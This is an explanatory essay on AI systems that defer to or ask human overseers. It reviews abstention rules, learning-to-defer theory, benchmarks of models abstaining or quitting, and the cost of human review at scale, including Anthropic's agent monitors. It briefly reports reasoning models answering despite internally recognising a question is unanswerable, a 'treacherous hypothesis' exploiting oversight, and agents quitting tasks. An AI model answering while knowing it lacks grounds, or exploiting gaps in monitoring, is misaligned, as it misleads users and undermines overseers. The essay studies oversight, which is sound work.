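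Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The learner has no way to tell which is which, and it cannot undo its choice. By some measures of performance, it would still count as successful after choosing wrongly, because from then on no action does better than any other. To avoid this, they run the mentor and the learner separately from the same starting state and compare their total rewards.

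In their proof, Plaut and colleagues build the learner in stages. They start with an ordinary learner that would see the right action after every step, and adapt it to work when it sees the right action only at randomly chosen steps. They then add the distance test, so that the learner asks whenever its proposed action has no nearby precedent. The last stage leaves the algorithm unchanged. Because the learner never sees payoffs, its guarantee against catastrophe holds simultaneously for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, including functions built from the probabilities of moving between states. They use this to show that the learner tends to reach states as good as the mentor's. If its regret in the catastrophe model is at most R, its shortfall in reward over T steps is at most (T + 1) · R.

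The shortfall in reward and the number of questions both grow no faster than about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of input dimensions. For a million steps, with the same factors left out, that gives about 32,000 questions for one dimension, 534,000 for 10 and 934,000 for 100. This improves on the 2024 result, but the authors say the growth is only barely slower than T when n is large. They suggest that collecting examples beforehand could considerably reduce the number of questions, because the mentor would no longer have to cover the whole input space.

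Plaut and colleagues believe theirs is the first proof that a learner can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded and high-stakes environment without restarts. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because producing the finite list of policies takes a lot of computation.

### What the guarantees need

Both designs assume realizability, meaning the true hypothesis is among those the learner considers. Cohen and colleagues require some hypothesis on the list to match the overseer exactly, and Plaut and colleagues require the mentor's policy to belong to the known class. If every hypothesis about the dog labeller relied on snow, Cohen's learner would name the wrong breed without asking, as the all-snow ensemble did.

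Cohen argued on the forum that realizability is less of a problem for an imitator than for a system that has to model the whole world, since the imitator can be bigger than the person it imitates. The paper more cautiously accepts that a computational model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person, and leaves approximate versions of the theorems to later work. Kosoy hoped to solve the problem with infra-Bayesianism, her framework in which a hypothesis can describe only part of reality, but Christiano was unsure that this would work.

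Plaut's distance test offers some protection even if all the policies are wrong, because it makes the learner ask about an unfamiliar input whatever they recommend. But this protection depends on how similarity is measured. In the paper's example of a spot on an X-ray, if the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, a good measure must not treat a 3.1 mm spot as similar to a 3 mm one.

This test fails when the distance measure is poor, as a distance-based detector does. Suppose the features come from a network that recognises huskies by snow, and the current policy recommends "German shepherd" for the husky in the meadow. The learner finds a nearby precedent and answers "German shepherd". This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes local generalization. That assumption fails for these features, but the learner can't detect the failure. The 2025 paper acknowledges that having exact distances would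 amount to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which nobody has.

Cohen's learner needs a prior that gives the true hypothesis enough weight and an α below that weight, but no measure of similarity. It keeps at most 1/α hypotheses, because the n-th ranked hypothesis has at most 1/n of the combined weight of the top n. If ten billion hypotheses have equal priors and have predicted equally well, a learner with an α of 0.0001 keeps only 10,000 of them, and the true one is probably not among those. A prior based on human judgement, such as the one in imitative generalization, might give the true hypothesis more weight than a prior based on program length does.

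Hubinger raised the practical problem that ordinary training produces a single neural network, roughly the hypothesis that fits best given the method's inductive bias, rather than a ranked list of plausible alternatives. Kosoy suggested training many networks from different starting points and checking whether they agree. Hubinger answered that networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike, and probably more so as they get larger. He came to regard Cohen's theorem as progress but still thought most of the danger came from the ways real training departs from Bayesian updating.

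Kosoy also questioned the assumption of a fair setting. When a person and a machine take "the same" action, the two events are physically different, and a treacherous hypothesis might exploit the difference.

All the guarantees are relative to the mentor's performance. If the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe approaches zero, a learner can have almost no regret and still cause a catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore want any high-stakes application to have a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better not to build the application if no such mentor exists.

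## When handing a question to a human helps

When a detector flags a question, the system can still answer, abstain, or defer to the overseer. The best choice depends on how often the model and the overseer are wrong about such questions, and on what happens while the question goes unanswered. The theorems about learners that ask for help assume the overseer is competent, but an overseer can make things worse.

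### The cost of leaving a question unanswered

The standard rule for abstaining comes from C. K. Chow, who analysed it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Count a wrong answer as a cost of 1 and an abstention as a fixed cost c. If the model's best answer is right with probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average, so the system should answer only if

p > 1 − c.

In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the penalty for deferring (c) is 0.2 and the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, so the system answers only when its probability of being right (p) is above 0.8. It would answer whether p was 0.88 or 0.96, so it only needs to determine whether p is above the threshold.

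Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how often the system abstains at each threshold. If each of a thousand answers has a 90 per cent chance of being right, about a hundred will be wrong. So if a model's probabilities were accurate on D′, developers could estimate its error rate there without any verified answers.

Distribution shift makes those probabilities unreliable. Under Chow's rule with c = 0.2, a network that is 95 per cent confident that the husky in the meadow is a German shepherd would answer instead of deferring. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes several thresholds related to the classes. A stricter threshold for German shepherds would help with the husky, but developers would need labelled photographs of huskies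 on grass to discover that they need one, and D has none.

### Coverage against error

Developers may also find it hard to put a number on c. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that might disengage itself. Instead of c, the paper uses coverage, the share of cases the system answers itself, and selective risk, the error rate on those cases. Developers can then set a maximum error rate and maximise coverage, or fix the coverage and minimise error. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) sets out both versions of the problem.

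Geifman and El-Yaniv wrote a procedure for the version with a fixed error. It ranks labelled images by the network's confidence and searches for the lowest threshold that keeps errors under the target. At each threshold it tries, it counts the mistakes among the accepted images and computes how high the true error rate could plausibly be, given that count. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that got about 6.5 per cent wrong when it answered everything:

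| Target error | Error on test images | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.9% | 96% |
| 2% | 1.5% | 85% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 79% |

The procedure keeps the true error below its computed bound with 99.9 per cent probability if the labelled images and the later ones are drawn independently from the same distribution. The guarantee therefore does not apply to D′ when the threshold was chosen on D. Coverage also falls much faster on harder tasks. On ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs, accepting 60 per cent of the images still left an error rate of 10 per cent.

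In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compare such results with an ideal model, which is always more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. If this model is right on a share *a* of all cases, it makes no errors until its coverage reaches *a*. Beyond that, its accuracy is *a* divided by its coverage. A model that is right on 70 per cent of flagged dogs could therefore at best answer 70 per cent of them without a mistake, or 85 per cent of them with about 82 per cent accuracy.

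Real systems do worse, which Rabanser and Papernot attribute to ambiguous labels, weak models, poor ranking, small samples and other factors, including distribution shift. Developers often try to improve them by recalibrating, which means rescaling the confidences to match observed accuracy. This barely affects the trade-off if the order of the cases stays the same. For example, if a mislabelled husky ranked above a correctly labelled malamute, it still does after recalibration, so the system still answers the husky first.

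### Comparing the model with the person it would ask

Chow's fixed cost poorly describes abstention when the model passes the case to a person who may also get it wrong. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced the fixed cost with that person's loss and called the result learning to defer. They imagine a model that detects melanoma but is inaccurate on a rare unpigmented form. If the doctor is even less accurate on that form, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. It should defer more readily than its own uncertainty would suggest on another illness that the doctor knows well. They prove that learning to defer reduces to abstaining at a fixed cost when the person's loss is the same on every case.

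Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best possible rule, which is to defer when the overseer is at least as likely to be right as the model. If asking has a cost of its own, the system should defer only if

model's expected error > overseer's expected error + cost of asking.

*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) gives a more general version that multiplies the overseer's error by a weight, so developers can count a human mistake as more or less serious than a machine's.

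Suppose that the dog network errs on 30 per cent of flagged photographs and that asking costs 0.05, which means developers would ask 20 questions to prevent one error. A labeller who does not know the breeds errs on 50 per cent of the photographs, and one with a good guide errs on 10 per cent. For 1,000 flagged photographs, the costs are:

| Who answers | Wrong answers | Cost of asking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
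| Model | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Labeller without a guide | 500 | 50 | 550 |
| Labeller with a good guide | 100 | 50 | 150 |

With the same model and detector, deferring to the unaided labeller nearly doubles the cost, while deferring to the labeller with the guide halves it. Deferring lowers the cost only if the labeller's error rate is below 25 per cent.

The averages can hide differences between photographs. Suppose the model errs on 60 per cent of 400 flagged photographs with unusual backgrounds and on 10 per cent of the other 600, which still makes 300 errors. The labeller with the guide errs on 10 per cent of both groups and should take only the 400, which reduces the total cost to 120. Even the labeller without a guide is slightly better than the model on the 400, and deferring only those would reduce the total cost to 280.

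To apply the rule, developers must estimate how often the overseer is wrong on each kind of case. Mozannar and Sontag's method uses examples with both a verified answer and the overseer's answer. It adds "defer" to the list of classes and trains the network to favour it where the overseer was right. But developers put questions into D because people answer them correctly, so a network trained this way on D would treat the overseer as infallible. The rule would then become Chow's rule with c = 0.05, and the system would send unfamiliar breeds to a labeller who had never heard of them.

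Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier and the deferral rule together so that a model of limited capacity can specialise. Suppose a simple classifier can handle only one of two groups of cases well, and the overseer handles the larger group perfectly. A classifier trained alone may compromise between the groups and do badly on both, but joint training can let it learn the smaller group and leave the larger one to the overseer.

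### When the model knows what the overseer cannot find out

Even a perfect deferral rule only picks the better of two answers, the model's and the overseer's, so it cannot help when both are wrong. Suppose a detector in the SmartVault flags 100 plans whose predicted videos all show the diamond in place, but 40 of these plans let a thief replace it with a fake. An overseer who judges by the video approves all 100. A vote among ten overseers gives the same result, because they all watch the same video. If the model's reporter has learned to simulate a human watching the video, it gives the same answer as the overseer for every plan, so deferring only takes up the overseer's time.

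Refusing every flagged plan would prevent all 40 thefts but would also block 60 harmless plans. So abstaining can be safer than deferring when appearances mislead people. The overseer could also treat the flag as evidence and become more suspicious, but would need some idea of how often flagged plans go wrong, which the videos don't show.

Deferral can also waste knowledge without anyone being deceived. A model trained on billions of past forecasting questions may have found patterns that no person knows. If it defers on an unfamiliar question, the planning office gets a human-level forecast made without those patterns, although it wanted the model because the model could do better.

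This is the main argument for imitative generalization, which, unlike deferral, tries to add to the overseer's knowledge. Imitative generalization would improve the overseer's answers only if the search put the relevant knowledge into z*. If z* did not mention tampering, a labeller watching the video would still conclude that the diamond was safe.

### Errors that people would catch

Many harmful errors involve no hidden knowledge. In Plaut's coffee robot example, the owner knows whether the vase matters. Anyone watching CoinRun can see the agent run past the coin. Plaut also cites a collision between a self-driving car and a pedestrian, which the US National Transportation Safety Board attributed partly to the car's failure to identify a person crossing outside a crosswalk. A human looking at the road would normally recognise a pedestrian there. In such cases the overseer's error is close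 to zero, so deferring helps whenever the model's error outweighs the burden of asking.

This reply is strong for systems that do work people understand. A household robot's worst mistakes may mostly be ones its owner would have prevented if asked. The reply is weaker for a system valued for finding flaws in code that engineers miss, and it should weaken further as people give such systems harder questions. An overseer's low error rate on familiar work is also poor evidence of how often they will err on flagged cases, so developers need to measure that rate on the kinds of case they expect the system to hand over.

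### Safe defaults and the cost of waiting

A person who could judge a case may not be able to do so in time. Geifman and El-Yaniv suggest that a driving network could detect in advance a situation it can't handle and alert the human driver, who is "hopefully not sleeping at that time". At 30 metres per second, a driver who needs five seconds to understand the situation travels 150 metres before acting. If the alarm sounds 100 metres from an obstacle, the car reaches the obstacle in about three seconds, before the driver acts. The deferral rule should therefore use the error rate of a distracted driver with about three seconds left, which may be much higher than the model's.

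The car could ask for help earlier, as soon as it predicted it might need some, but it would raise more false alarms. Or the driver could watch the road throughout, which would remove much of the benefit of automation.

A system that abstains or waits for help also needs a safe default. Plaut's theoretical work on learners that cannot ask for help assumes a default that may earn little reward but never causes a catastrophe. Many tasks have such a default. For example, leaving a photograph unlabelled harms nobody. But a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway is in danger, and an agent that halts halfway through a bank transfer may leave the money in neither account. For such tasks, developers have to design the default and test it like any other behaviour.

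Delay can also do harm directly. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) mentions system administration during a security incident as a situation where most available actions are risky and an agent should be able to pause. But pausing also gives an intruder more time. Suppose each minute of waiting adds a loss of 0.02, on a scale where an error is a loss of 1, and the overseer takes ten minutes to reply. If the overseer errs 10 per cent of the time, the expected loss from asking is 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.35 per case. A model that errs 30 per cent of the time has an expected loss of 0.30, so it should act even though it errs three times as often as the overseer.

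### Language models and unanswerable questions

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models abstain when a question has no definite answer. They gave 20 models questions from 20 datasets, including more than 35,000 that a model should not answer directly. Some of these have no known answer, some rest on false premises, and others leave out a fact that the answer depends on. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Declining, expressing uncertainty and pointing out the missing information all counted as abstaining. A small language model judged the responses, and its verdicts matched human labels in 88 per cent of a sample.

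The main measure was recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of well-known mysteries to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Model size hardly mattered, since Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the 8 billion version.

Training for step-by-step reasoning made models worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that abstention fell by 24 per cent on average. It fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects such training targets. When the researchers removed everything but the final question from a mathematics problem, the reasoning models often invented the missing facts. Letting one of them reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable problems, but its abstention stayed the same or got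 worse.

The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning before giving a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. A better detector would not be enough in these cases, because the model already has a usable warning sign and answers anyway.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards verifiably correct answers. Chow's rule shows why this is plausible. If a wrong answer and an abstention both earn no reward, abstaining is as bad as being wrong, so c is 1, the threshold is zero, and the model does best by always guessing. Developers could change the incentive by penalising wrong answers more than abstentions.

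A system prompt that described when to abstain raised recall without making the models much more likely to abstain on answerable questions. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better. The benchmark also does not test whether a model can tell a knowledgeable overseer from an ignorant one, which the deferral rule requires it to do.

### Agents that can quit

An agent that uses tools can do more damage than one that only answers questions. Bonagiri and colleagues tested 12 language models as agents in 144 scenarios, using a language model to simulate tools such as bank accounts, medical records and smart locks. The user's instructions were harmless but left out something important. In one example, the user asks the agent to give Alice Smith delivery access without making clear which Alice Smith.

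Each model worked under three prompts. One did not mention quitting, one said that the agent could quit at any time, and one listed four situations in which it had to quit, such as when it could not rule out negative consequences. Another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. The permission to quit raised safety by 0.17 on average. The detailed instructions raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Results with the detailed instructions varied widely between models:

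| Model | Safety, before → after | Helpfulness, before → after | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

The average loss of helpfulness is a little misleading because most of the open-weight models rarely quit, and their helpfulness rose slightly on average. Among the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by about 0.10, which is still a good trade-off. Claude 4 Sonnet quit nearly three-quarters of its tasks with almost no loss of helpfulness, probably because it had been handling many of them badly. Bonagiri and colleagues likewise conclude that the agents mostly quit tasks they would have failed.

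However, the scenarios favour quitting. All of them contain a gap in the instructions, so the experiment does not measure how often the same prompt would make an agent abandon a clear and harmless task. Most also involve actions that can wait until the user replies. The user usually knows the missing fact, so the scenarios are good examples of errors that a person could prevent.

### Agents that can hand over control

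*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that can hand control to an expert. Its benchmark, YRC-Bench, has 19 environments drawn from grid mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks. A "novice" agent that has mastered the training tasks faces different ones, and an expert who is good at the new tasks is available. At every step, a coordination policy decides whether the novice or the expert acts, with a reward penalty for each step the expert takes. The policy cannot practise with the expert beforehand.

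Danesh and colleagues chose the threshold for asking for help without using the expert. They simulated the setup on the training tasks, where a deliberately undertrained agent stood in for the novice and the real novice stood in for the expert. This worked fairly well, and methods tuned this way came first in 14 of the 19 environments.

The methods did less well. Across 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies, no method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random with a well-chosen probability beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Performance improved substantially in 10 environments when the researchers drew candidate policies from training with the expert on the test tasks, which a real developer could not do. The experts were competent programs that replied at once, so these shortfalls come from asking at the wrong moments. Human experts would also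 make errors and take time to reply.

Plaut reports results from a newer CoinRun test, which he ran with Pavel Czempin and others in 2026, with the coin in a random place. When the agent asks for help, a mentor takes over for the rest of the level. Two simple methods did best. In one, the agent asks when its highest action probability is low. In the other, it asks with a small fixed probability at every step, so the longer it is stuck, the more likely it is to get help. Ensembles and a more elaborate out-of-distribution detector did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask.

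Plaut suggests that a small yellow coin in a new position is a subtler change than those detectors were built to find. He also cautions that asking for help after a long time without success works in CoinRun only because running to the wall does no harm. An agent with a dangerous mistaken goal could cause harm before it asked.

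## The human time that deferral needs at scale

The deferral rule puts a fixed price on each question, which makes sense while the overseer has time to spare. A service that handles millions of cases a day can use up that time. The hours of human review it needs each day are

hours = N · [s · c + (1 − s) · f] · m / 60,

where N is the number of cases, s the share that are truly new, c the share of new cases that the detector catches, f the share of familiar cases it flags by mistake, and m the minutes a person spends on each flagged case.

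### False alarms when new cases are rare

Suppose a service handles 10 million cases a day, and 0.1 per cent of them, or 10,000, are unlike anything in D. Its detector catches 95 per cent of the new cases and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the familiar ones. That makes 9,500 correct flags and 499,500 false alarms, or 509,000 flagged cases in all, of which under 2 per cent are new. At two minutes per case, reviewing them takes about 17,000 hours a day, or some 2,100 reviewers working eight-hour days. If the service runs all year and each reviewer works 220 days, it needs about 3,500 reviewers.

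The detector in this example is good, with an AUROC of about 0.99 if its scores for familiar and new cases follow bell curves of equal width. But there are 999 familiar cases for every new one, so even a small error rate on familiar cases produces far more false flags than correct ones. A reviewer would see about 240 cases a day, four or five of them new.

A lower false-alarm rate changes the picture:

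| False alarms | New cases caught | Cases flagged | Share of flags that are new | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 509,000 | 1.9% | 2,121 |
| 1% | 95% | 109,400 | 8.7% | 456 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 19,490 | 49% | 81 |
| 0.1% | 58% | 15,780 | 37% | 66 |

In the last row, developers keep the original detector but raise its threshold until only 0.1 per cent of familiar cases set it off. It then misses about 4,200 new cases a day instead of 500. To catch 95 per cent of new cases at that false-alarm rate, they would need a detector with an AUROC of about 0.9996. The best online detector that Johnston and colleagues tested averaged 0.852. Assuming equal bell curves again, a detector with that average would have to flag 57 per cent of familiar cases to catch 95 per cent of new ones, and the service would need about 23,600 reviewers.

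### Whether the load falls over time

In the theorems about learners that ask for help, the rate of asking falls towards zero under certain assumptions. But in the example above, learning about the new cases would barely reduce the human work. A substantial reduction would require a lower false-alarm rate, because even if no new cases arrived, the detector would still flag 5 per cent of the 10 million familiar cases, or 500,000 a day.

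Unfamiliar cases will also keep arriving because the world changes. If a new law made 20 per cent of one day's cases unfamiliar, the same detector would flag 2.3 million cases, and the service would need about 9,600 reviewers that day.

People also give more capable systems work they would not have given earlier ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves finished models. Developers who give agents longer and less familiar work are therefore likely to see more cases where a person still has to step in.

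Longer tasks can also make each question slower to answer, because the reviewer has to find out what the agent has done so far. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR, which measures the length of task AI systems can complete, found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours. If the average flagged case took ten minutes to review instead of two, the 509,000 flags would need about 10,600 reviewers.

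If one long task replaces many short ones, the agent may ask fewer questions, depending on what the detector examines. If an agent makes 120 decisions during a task and the detector has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate on each, the agent will stop about six times on average and will finish only about one task in 500 without stopping. A detector that examined only the finished task would raise fewer alarms, but by then the agent might have done something irreversible.

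It is uncertain how these effects balance in practice. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data may not show whether people's ability to oversee AI research can keep pace as AI accelerates that research, and they propose metrics to track this.

### Many agents waiting at once

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, gives figures on how the company oversees its own AI agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. If each agent asked one two-minute question an hour, 1,000 people would have to be answering questions at all times.

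If the agents asked questions independently, the number of open questions would usually stay near 1,000, and 1,100 reviewers on duty would almost always be enough. But copies of one model share their training, and probably their detector, so an event unfamiliar to one is likely to be unfamiliar to all. If all 30,000 stopped at once, 1,100 reviewers would need about 55 minutes to answer each agent once. If the event was hard to understand and each answer took 20 minutes, they would need about nine hours.

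Christiano raised this worry in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The events most likely to stop every system at once, such as a financial crash or a widespread power failure, are also ones in which waiting can do harm. If the cautious systems stop, less cautious ones could keep acting.

Kosoy replied that people could leave this problem to AI. Instead of supervising trillions of robots, they would start with a single AI project that researched how to organise the world, and she expected it to find a better solution than people could. At first, people would only have to answer that project's questions. However, others would have to wait until the project had finished before running large numbers of agents, and companies are already running them.

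### What reviewers do when the queue grows

The staffing figures assume that the five-hundredth review gets as much attention as the first. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where the work sent to reviewers grew much faster than the number of reviewers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging it makes the change part of the product. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

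The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its level, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that received automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

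The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This does not prove that people read less carefully, since a reviewer can read a pull request carefully and still approve it without comment. But reviewers did have more to read, because they reviewed more pull requests and the median one grew from 35 to 61 lines.

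He et al. found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures can miss defects, incidents and code that has become harder to maintain. The study also covers only one company, where reviewers were checking ordinary work. A deferring system would send reviewers cases it had flagged as unusual.

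That difference should make reviewers more careful, but frequent false alarms would tend to make them less careful. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little checking. He and colleagues cite a warning from research on automation that people rely too much on a system when they cannot keep up with what they supervise. In the worked example, a reviewer who assumed without looking that every flagged case was familiar would be right 98 per cent of the time. If reviewers examined only one flagged case in three and approved the rest unread, they would examine about 32 per cent of the new cases, even though the detector caught 95 per cent.

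Human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can ask for permission before it acts, but some users respond to the demand on their time by approving its actions automatically. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that experienced users do this more often, though they still interrupt the agent, and that the longest sessions grew from under 25 minutes of uninterrupted work to over 45 in three months. The finding about automatic approval doesn't measure how often people approve requests they should have refused, and experienced users may have learned which work is safe to leave alone. But users who approve everything automatically have to notice problems without being prompted, which deferral was supposed to make unnecessary.

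### What imitative generalization costs instead

Deferral needs human time for every flagged case, so its cost grows with the number of cases. Imitative generalization needs most of its human time before the system goes into use, and that cost grows mainly with the number of new domains. No measured costs exist for the full scheme, but made-up figures for one domain can show how they would add up:

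| Work | Judgements | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging how plausible hypotheses are | 20,000 | 15 | 5,000 |
| Judging labels in D under a given hypothesis | 50,000 | 3 | 2,500 |
| Answering a random sample of D′ using z* | 50,000 | 6 | 5,000 |

The total is 12,500 hours. Deferral uses more than that in one day with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, and takes about 19 days to use as much with a 0.1 per cent rate.

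The human time needed to check a domain hardly depends on how many questions the domain contains. A thousand random checks measure the model's average rate of disagreement with people equally well whether D′ has ten thousand questions or ten billion. This is a strong advantage over deferral when the set of questions is large and stable and the questions are similar.

Imitative generalization's advantage shrinks when D′ changes often. If z* still covers the new questions, developers only have to collect a new sample of human answers, which takes 5,000 hours in this example. Otherwise, they also have to search again and collect more judgements about hypotheses. If each new domain takes the full 12,500 hours, imitative generalization needs more human time than deferral at a 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate when new domains arrive more often than every 19 days. A general assistant might meet new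 domains much more often than that, although one broad z could cover many of them. Deferral also takes some work for each domain, since developers may have to reset the threshold and train reviewers.

The made-up figures may also be far too low. If people had to consult a library-sized z for three hours before each answer, the 5,000 hours of labelling would become 150,000. Searching for z* adds a large and uncertain amount of computing, and people have to judge new hypotheses for as long as the search continues.

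The number of cases matters again if developers want assurance about rare failures. To be 95 per cent confident that the model departs from people's answers less than once in 10 million cases, they would need about 30 million random checks with no disagreements. At six minutes each, those checks would take 3 million hours. A service with ten times as many cases would need ten times as many checks to give the same confidence that expected daily failures are below the same limit.

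### Ways to reduce the load

Developers can use reviewers' answers to improve the detector. In the example, careful reviewers would identify nearly 500,000 false alarms a day, which is plenty of data for learning which familiar cases the detector wrongly flags. But if tired reviewers marked two-thirds of the new cases as familiar, developers would add about 6,300 wrong labels a day, and the retrained detector would learn not to flag the cases it was built to find.

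Reviewers could also answer similar questions in batches. If software sorted the 509,000 flags into groups of 50 and a person spent five minutes on each group, about 106 reviewers could handle them. Grouping would work best when thousands of agents stopped for the same reason, because one answer could let them all resume. It would work badly if the new cases were scattered among the false alarms. About 61 per cent of the groups would then contain at least one new case, but a reviewer who read one case from each group would see a new one in only about 2 per cent of them. The software might also group cases by the same features that misled the detector, and so put a flawed program with 49 sound ones that look like it.

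Another option is to review only the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. At two minutes per flag, reviewing the top 2 per cent would take about 42 people. This is sensible where the stakes are obvious, as when one payment is for a million pounds and another is for ten. Where they aren't, the system has to estimate the potential harm in an unfamiliar situation. He et al. advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and to set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly. Plaut argues that in high-stakes fields people should not deploy agents they cannot at least partly supervise, but acknowledges that commercial pressure may lead them to do so anyway.

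Using AI assistants to review flags before people do would save the most human time. Suppose an assistant dismisses 98 per cent of the false alarms and passes on 90 per cent of the new cases. People would then receive 18,540 cases a day, which 77 reviewers could handle. The detector and assistant together would catch about 86 per cent of new cases.

Anthropic already filters its agents' work in a similar way, though its monitors look for dangerous behaviour rather than unfamiliar questions. Mint reports that an automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and that in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system examines transcripts, the records of what agents did, and flags one or two in every 1,000, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). Mint reports that roughly 100,000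 flagged transcripts a week go to further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a person. If a person spent half an hour on each transcript, reviewing 50 would take 25 hours a week, and reviewing all 100,000 would take 1,250 people working full time. The safety of this arrangement depends on how many of the other 99,950 transcripts a person would have wanted to see.

Automated reviewers catch some mistakes that people miss. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change to Anthropic's code. A retrospective analysis found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. All of those bugs had reached users, so this would have been a real improvement, but the reviewer would still have missed about two-thirds of them.

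Adding more assistants would help only if they made different mistakes. Three assistants that each caught a third of the bugs independently would catch about 70 per cent in total, but three that caught the same third would do no better than one. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of Nature-family papers with 45 expert scientists, suggests that AI reviewers overlap a good deal. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.4 per cent for pairs of people. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8 per cent were correct, so the study recommends adding AI reviewers to a human panel but not replacing the panel with them.

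*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports similar results from a trial at the AI conference AAAI-26. In the trial's survey, 53.9 per cent of respondents found the AI reviews useful, but 49.4 per cent agreed that they had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught. These are opinions about reviews of scientific papers, so they are weak evidence about flagged cases in other work.

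People who use an assistant also have to trust it on unfamiliar cases. Plaut points out that an AI supervisor can misgeneralise too. An assistant built from the same model as the system it checks might dismiss a case for the same reason that the system got it wrong. People could check the assistant by reviewing a random sample of the cases it dismisses. In the example, it would dismiss about 490,000 cases a day, including 950 new ones. Reviewing a daily sample of 1,000 would take four or five people, who would have to recognise about two new cases, on average, among some 998 false alarms.

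## Using a human-endorsed hypothesis and deferral together

Imitative generalization gives people a hypothesis, z*, to apply to new questions, but it doesn't check whether the questions have changed again or whether z* is wrong. Deferral can catch some unusual questions, but the overseer may not know the answers. Developers could combine the two in at least three ways. They could use a detector to find cases unlike the ones people labelled using z*, give z* to the overseer, or keep several plausible hypotheses and ask a person when those hypotheses give different answers.

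### Watching for questions that z* was never tried on

The final model's error rate on the sample of D′ that people labelled is weak evidence of how accurate it will be on different questions that arrive a year later. Developers can use a detector to compare new questions with the sample and identify when to collect more human answers.

This is easier than the detector's usual task. A detector that compares photographs with D may flag the husky in the meadow, but there is no reason to flag it when the comparison is with D′, because people have already labelled huskies on grass. Developers also only need to know that the mix of questions has changed, which is much easier to see in a large batch than in a single case.

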